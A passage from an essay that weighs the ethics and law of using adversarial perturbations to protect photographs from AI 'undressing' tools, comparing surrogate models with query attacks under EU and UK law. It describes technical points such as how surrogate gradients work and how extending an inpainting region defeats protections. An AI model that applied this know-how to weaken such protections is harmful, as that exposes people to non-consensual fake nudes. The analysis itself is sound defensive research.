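The conclusion depends on all three premises. The weakest is that querying does less harm, which is also the one Yeh and colleagues' own attack relies on.

### Does a useful surrogate have to undress people?

An attacker needs a surrogate's Jacobian and has no use for its pictures. In principle, then, a surrogate could have a useful Jacobian and a harmless output. But this becomes harder as the surrogate gets better. Suppose its Jacobian matched the target's at every possible picture. The difference between the two outputs could then never change as the input changes, so

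$$S(x) = T(x) + c$$

for some fixed picture $c$. Anyone who had the target's output for a single photograph could calculate $c$, subtract it and own a working undressing tool. A perfect surrogate is therefore a copy of the target, whatever its builder intended.

Attacks can work with surrogates that are far from perfect. By the formulas of Cheng and colleagues, a gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.03 to the target's hidden gradient is worth more than 50 queries per step. Attacks using networks that only reconstruct or recognise faces have disrupted some face editors and face swappers, so a surrogate for those targets does not have to do what the target does.

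The premise holds better for nullifying attacks on undressing tools, because a network that only rebuilds faces provides no useful gradient for them on its own. But an attacker can still combine its Jacobian with the target's output difference $d$. For example, a harmless surrogate that returns its input unchanged has the identity matrix as its Jacobian, so the estimated gradient is $2d$. In the earlier two-pixel example this is $(2, -1)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true gradient of $(1.8, -0.6)$.

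But that example has a nearly diagonal Jacobian. With a tool that paints a body over masked clothes, this estimate would have the same weakness as the self-guiding prior, because the output difference would direct the attack to pixels that have little influence on the result.

Another option is to imitate only a harmless part of the target. DeepNude located the clothes first, and a network that only locates clothes can't undress anyone. A perturbation that misled such a network might also mislead DeepNude's clothes detector. But this wouldn't stop a user who marks the clothes by hand, and researchers don't appear to have tried this approach on any undressing tool.

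### Leaks, training pictures and public code

The danger of theft or misuse depends on how the defender handles the surrogate. She can keep it on a computer with no network connection, let few people use it and delete it once she has computed the perturbations. These precautions work well for a single study but less well for a service that protects the public. A surrogate is worth building only if it is used on many photographs (93 or more in the earlier estimates), so the defenders who gain most from one have to keep it.

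Secrecy also makes the research harder to check. Yeh and colleagues published their source code, as researchers in this field often do. Someone who builds a surrogate of an undressing tool must either publish a harmful model or ask readers to trust results they can't reproduce.

Deleting the model doesn't undo the harm to the people in its training pictures. Even women who had agreed to the publication of their nude photographs had not agreed to their use in training DeepNude. A defender who trains a surrogate without the target's outputs would need a similar collection. If she uses the target's outputs instead, she has to generate thousands of fake nudes.

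Defenders can reply that one more undressing tool makes little difference because such tools are already easy to find, and there is strong evidence that they are. People could still run DeepNude on various online platforms after it was withdrawn, according to *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), an essay on the limits of research and publication. Yeh and colleagues list DeepNude's published source code in their bibliography. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of undressing communities on the forum 4chan, describes an audit of 20 websites that sell undressing services, some of which also put their subjects into sexual positions.

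General-purpose tools have made it even easier to produce sexualised pictures of real people. In January 2026, users of X had the chatbot Grok make such pictures, including some of minors. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) cites audits that found that more than half of the image-editing requests involving people were attempts to undress them.

The wide availability of these tools is a poor reason to build another one, though. If a published tool resembles the hidden target closely enough, the defender can use it as her surrogate instead of building one. If none does, she would be making something the public doesn't yet have. The argument from availability will also weaken if the laws described below succeed. Authorities can close a website but can't recall a leaked file that runs on anyone's computer, so each closure would make a leaked surrogate more attractive.

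### What querying does to the person in the photograph

Yeh and colleagues don't discuss what querying an undressing tool involves. Of their three test generators, the closest to such a tool is one that recolours shirts in full-body photographs. Their attack on it averaged 79,934 queries per photograph. At that rate, an undressing service would receive that many versions of one woman's photograph and return as many pictures of her.

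Many of those pictures would be convincing fakes, because the attack undoes the edit only gradually, over thousands of queries. The operator could keep everything, including fakes of a woman they might otherwise never have come across.

The defender may also have to pay the operator. If an undressing site charged as much as ordinary translation services do, the queries for one photograph would cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and a defender protecting a few dozen photographs would pay the operator many times that.

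Someone who prefers queries can reply that the woman can agree to the procedure, that the operator could find the photograph anyway if she is about to publish it, and that querying creates no new tool. They can also point to attacks that need far fewer queries, such as the one by Ruiz and colleagues on changes of facial expression. But changing an expression is a much smaller edit than removing clothes, and consent to one publication is different from consent to thousands of fakes on a stranger's server.

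The objection does not apply if the tool runs on the defender's own computer, as DeepNude did, because the operator sees nothing. But the defender then has the model's weights, so she needs neither queries nor a surrogate.

A surrogate also generates a fake at each gradient step, but these fakes exist only in the memory of the defender's computer, where nobody has to look at them. Even a surrogate trained on the target's outputs exposes the defender's clients less than a query attack does. The pictures she sends to the target to collect those outputs don't have to show her clients, and once she has the surrogate, she can compute the attack without sending their photographs to the target.

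| Method | New undressing tool | Nude photographs of real people needed | Client's photograph sent to the operator | Payment to the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate trained independently | Yes | Thousands | No | None |
| Surrogate copied from the target's outputs | Yes | None, but the target makes thousands of fakes | No | Possibly, once |
| Published undressing tool as surrogate | No | None beyond those its creator used | No | None, if it is free |
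| Query attack | No | None | Up to tens of thousands of times | Possibly, for every client |
| Harmless surrogate | No | None | No | None |

The harmless surrogate is clearly the most ethical choice, but it has not been proven to protect against undressing. A query attack is better for the public than a surrogate that copies the unethical generator, because it leaves no dangerous file behind, but it is worse for the woman it is meant to protect. The moral case for the attack by Yeh and colleagues is therefore less clear than their sentence implies.

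### What tests on hair, glasses and shirts leave unproved

Yeh and colleagues avoided the ethical objection in their own experiments by attacking only harmless generators for hair, glasses and shirts, so their surrogates were harmless too. They present the attack as protection against DeepNude, but these experiments don't show whether it would work on DeepNude.

One difficulty with the success criterion is that the required score of 75 covers the whole picture. Suppose a generator repaints 40,000 pixels, all by the same amount, and the attack restores 30,000 of them exactly. The score is 75, which counts as a success. The remaining 10,000 pixels are a patch of blond hair if the target is the hair generator, but they could be an exposed breast if it is an undressing tool.

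Qiwei and colleagues make a similar complaint about protections against newer undressing methods. These methods use inpainting, in which a diffusion model repaints a marked region of a photograph and keeps the rest. Researchers had tested the protections on harmless edits, such as changing the background, and measured how much the output differed from what the forger would have got without the protection. Qiwei and colleagues found almost no correlation between two such measures and the absence of nudity (-0.16 and -0.18). This is a problem for distorting attacks, whose loss measures the same kind of difference. It matters less for nullifying attacks, which compare the output with the original photograph.

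Their benchmark also provides the direct test that is missing for image-to-image GANs. They generated 648 pictures of fictional clothed adults, covering two genders, 27 nationalities and four settings, and tested four protections against Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model. Earlier researchers had designed the protections for this model, so the defenders knew their target. The DefenseScore combines a detector of exposed body parts with a measure of visible skin. It is 1 when both are zero and 0 when both are at their maximum. The table shows the average score when the forger marks exactly the region the defender expected and when the forger's region extends 7 pixels further.

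| Protection | Expected region | Region extended by 7 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.489 | 0.146 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.328 | 0.174 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.420 | 0.372 |
| AdvPaint | 0.951 | 0.739 |
| DiffVax | 0.641 | 0.159 |

With the expected region, PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard scored worse than no protection. DiffVax scored better but left highly visible noise on the photographs. Only AdvPaint worked well, and its score fell to 0.457 when the region was extended by 15 pixels and to 0.283 at 31 pixels. Forgers can weaken the protection this way without knowing it exists, because standard inpainting software can extend and blur the region as a routine step.

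Qiwei and colleagues conclude that this step breaks every method. That is too strong for AdvPaint at 7 pixels, where its score falls because undressing becomes easier in general, and unprotected photographs also score much lower. AdvPaint's advantage over no protection there is 0.46 with the expected region and 0.59 with the extended one.

After the edit, a face-recognition network's similarity score was 0.60 without protection and about 0.10 with PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard or AdvPaint. A fake does less harm if nobody can recognise the woman in it, but these perturbations cover the face, so they may lower the network's score while people who know her still recognise her.

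These results concern diffusion models, and an older GAN might be easier to disrupt. They still matter to the moral argument because they show a limit on what a surrogate could achieve. Three of the four protections computed a perturbation for each photograph with full access to a model, which is the most a perfect surrogate could offer, and two of those three made matters worse. The case for building a dangerous surrogate depends on the protection it would provide, and access to the right gradient evidently doesn't guarantee any.

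### What research ethics asks

The best-known guidance for this kind of work is the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 for research on computers and networks. It adapts the principles of medical research ethics into four principles: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Beneficence means weighing likely harms against likely benefits and reducing the harms where possible.

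Respect for persons counts most clearly against training a surrogate on nude photographs, because the people in them did not volunteer and usually can't be asked for consent. It also counts against querying an undressing service with the portraits researchers normally use, such as the celebrity photographs in CelebA. Using these portraits to attack a hair-colouring generator does not harm the celebrities, but an undressing service would make fake nudes of them.

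Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. Women are the main victims of undressing tools, so they would benefit most from protection against them, but they would also suffer most if the copied model leaked. A benefit to women in general doesn't compensate the particular woman whose picture someone undresses with the leaked model.

Qiwei and colleagues used a more careful design. They consider it unethical to put photographs of real people through an undressing process, and think doing so risks harm even with informed consent. They therefore used invented subjects and covered the exposed parts in the published pictures. They also did not train an undressing tool, because the public model could already make the edit. They judge the work justified because the abuse is growing and no technical countermeasure is ready for use.

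The average scores in their main results come from about 19,440 edited pictures (648 people, three regions, and ten versions of each photograph, including the unprotected one). Yeh and colleagues' attack would make more edited pictures than that of a single real woman.

Image-to-image GAN researchers could borrow most of this design and test on invented people, but finding a target model would be harder. There is no general-purpose public GAN equivalent to Stable Diffusion, so they would have to run a published undressing tool or build a new one. Using invented people would keep real people out of the test pictures but would not protect those in the training pictures.

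*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* advises more caution in publishing research on applications that reveal or generate traits connected to sexuality. Its other example is a network that Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang trained to infer sexual orientation from faces. They presented their result as a warning that such a network threatens the privacy and safety of gay men and women. Building such a network to warn about it resembles building an undressing tool to defend against it. The important difference is that a warning has to be public to work, while a defender can keep her surrogate secret and publish only the protected photographs.

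Research on the attacks can also help people who run unethical generators. Yeh and colleagues propose future work on making image-to-image GANs less vulnerable, for the sake of safety-critical applications. A method that protects a street-scene translator from malicious perturbations would presumably also protect an undressing tool from perturbations meant to defend its victims.

### What the law allows

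The law distinguishes between building a surrogate, running it and querying an undressing service, and what is legal differs between the European Union and the United Kingdom.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban the marketing, putting into service and use of AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. It covers systems intended to generate such images, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. Using a system is illegal only if the user's purpose is to generate the images.

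As worded, the ban probably does not cover a surrogate kept in the laboratory. According to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. The AI Act also has a general exemption for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that sells photo protection could not easily rely on that exemption, but it could ask each client for explicit consent. That consent would not cover the people in the training pictures, who might have claims under data protection law or other rules.

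Querying an undressing service is harder to defend legally when the person in the photograph has not agreed. The defender can argue that she is trying to prevent fakes, but she is generating them to do so. The research exemption is also unlikely to help, because the operator didn't develop the service for research. A recital allows red-teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, where national law permits it, but only in connection with the separate ban on child sexual abuse material.

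England and Wales have gone further by making it an offence to make, adapt or supply a generator of "purported intimate images". The offence, under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, took effect on 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. A generator can be a program, electronic information or a service, so a file of model weights would qualify. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused made it to generate such images.

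A defender would reply that she made her surrogate to compute gradients. A prosecutor could point out that it makes a fake nude every time it runs, and that the definition includes anything that facilitates the creation of such images. She would then need a defence, and the Act has none for research as such. Two of its defences might fit:

- She took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using the tool to create intimate images without consent. Isolating the computer, restricting access and deleting the model would all be evidence of this.
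- She acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Making a fake nude of an adult without consent is itself a crime in England and Wales, so protecting photographs against it arguably qualifies.

She would have to prove one of these defences herself, and because the offence is new, courts have had little chance to decide how far either extends. The other defences are for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The offence doesn't mention possession, so it doesn't cover downloading a published undressing tool and leaving it unchanged, though retraining the tool would probably count as adapting it. British law is therefore consistent with the ethical argument that a defender should prefer an existing tool to a new one.

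The rules are stricter for tools that create child sexual abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to possess one, punishable by up to five years in prison, though this part was not yet in force when the Act became law. The Home Office's factsheet on the Act describes a "Technology Testing Defence", which lets the Secretary of State permit chosen organisations to hold these tools, for example to test what they can do.

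According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister, Lord Hanson, described to the House of Lords a defence for authorised testers that also extends to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Whether it would help someone who builds a surrogate of an undressing tool depends on which organisations and offences the regulations cover. An authorised body could in principle hold one surrogate and use it to protect everyone's photographs, which would address much of the concern about leaks.

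An ordinary defender can't lawfully protect a schoolgirl's photograph by querying an undressing service, because a single query could produce a sexual abuse image of her. Creating such an image is a crime in Britain, even when an AI system makes it, and neither her consent nor her parents' would change that. Running a working surrogate on her photograph would create the same kind of image on the defender's own computer. Protection for children's photographs therefore has to be computed on models that can't undress anyone.
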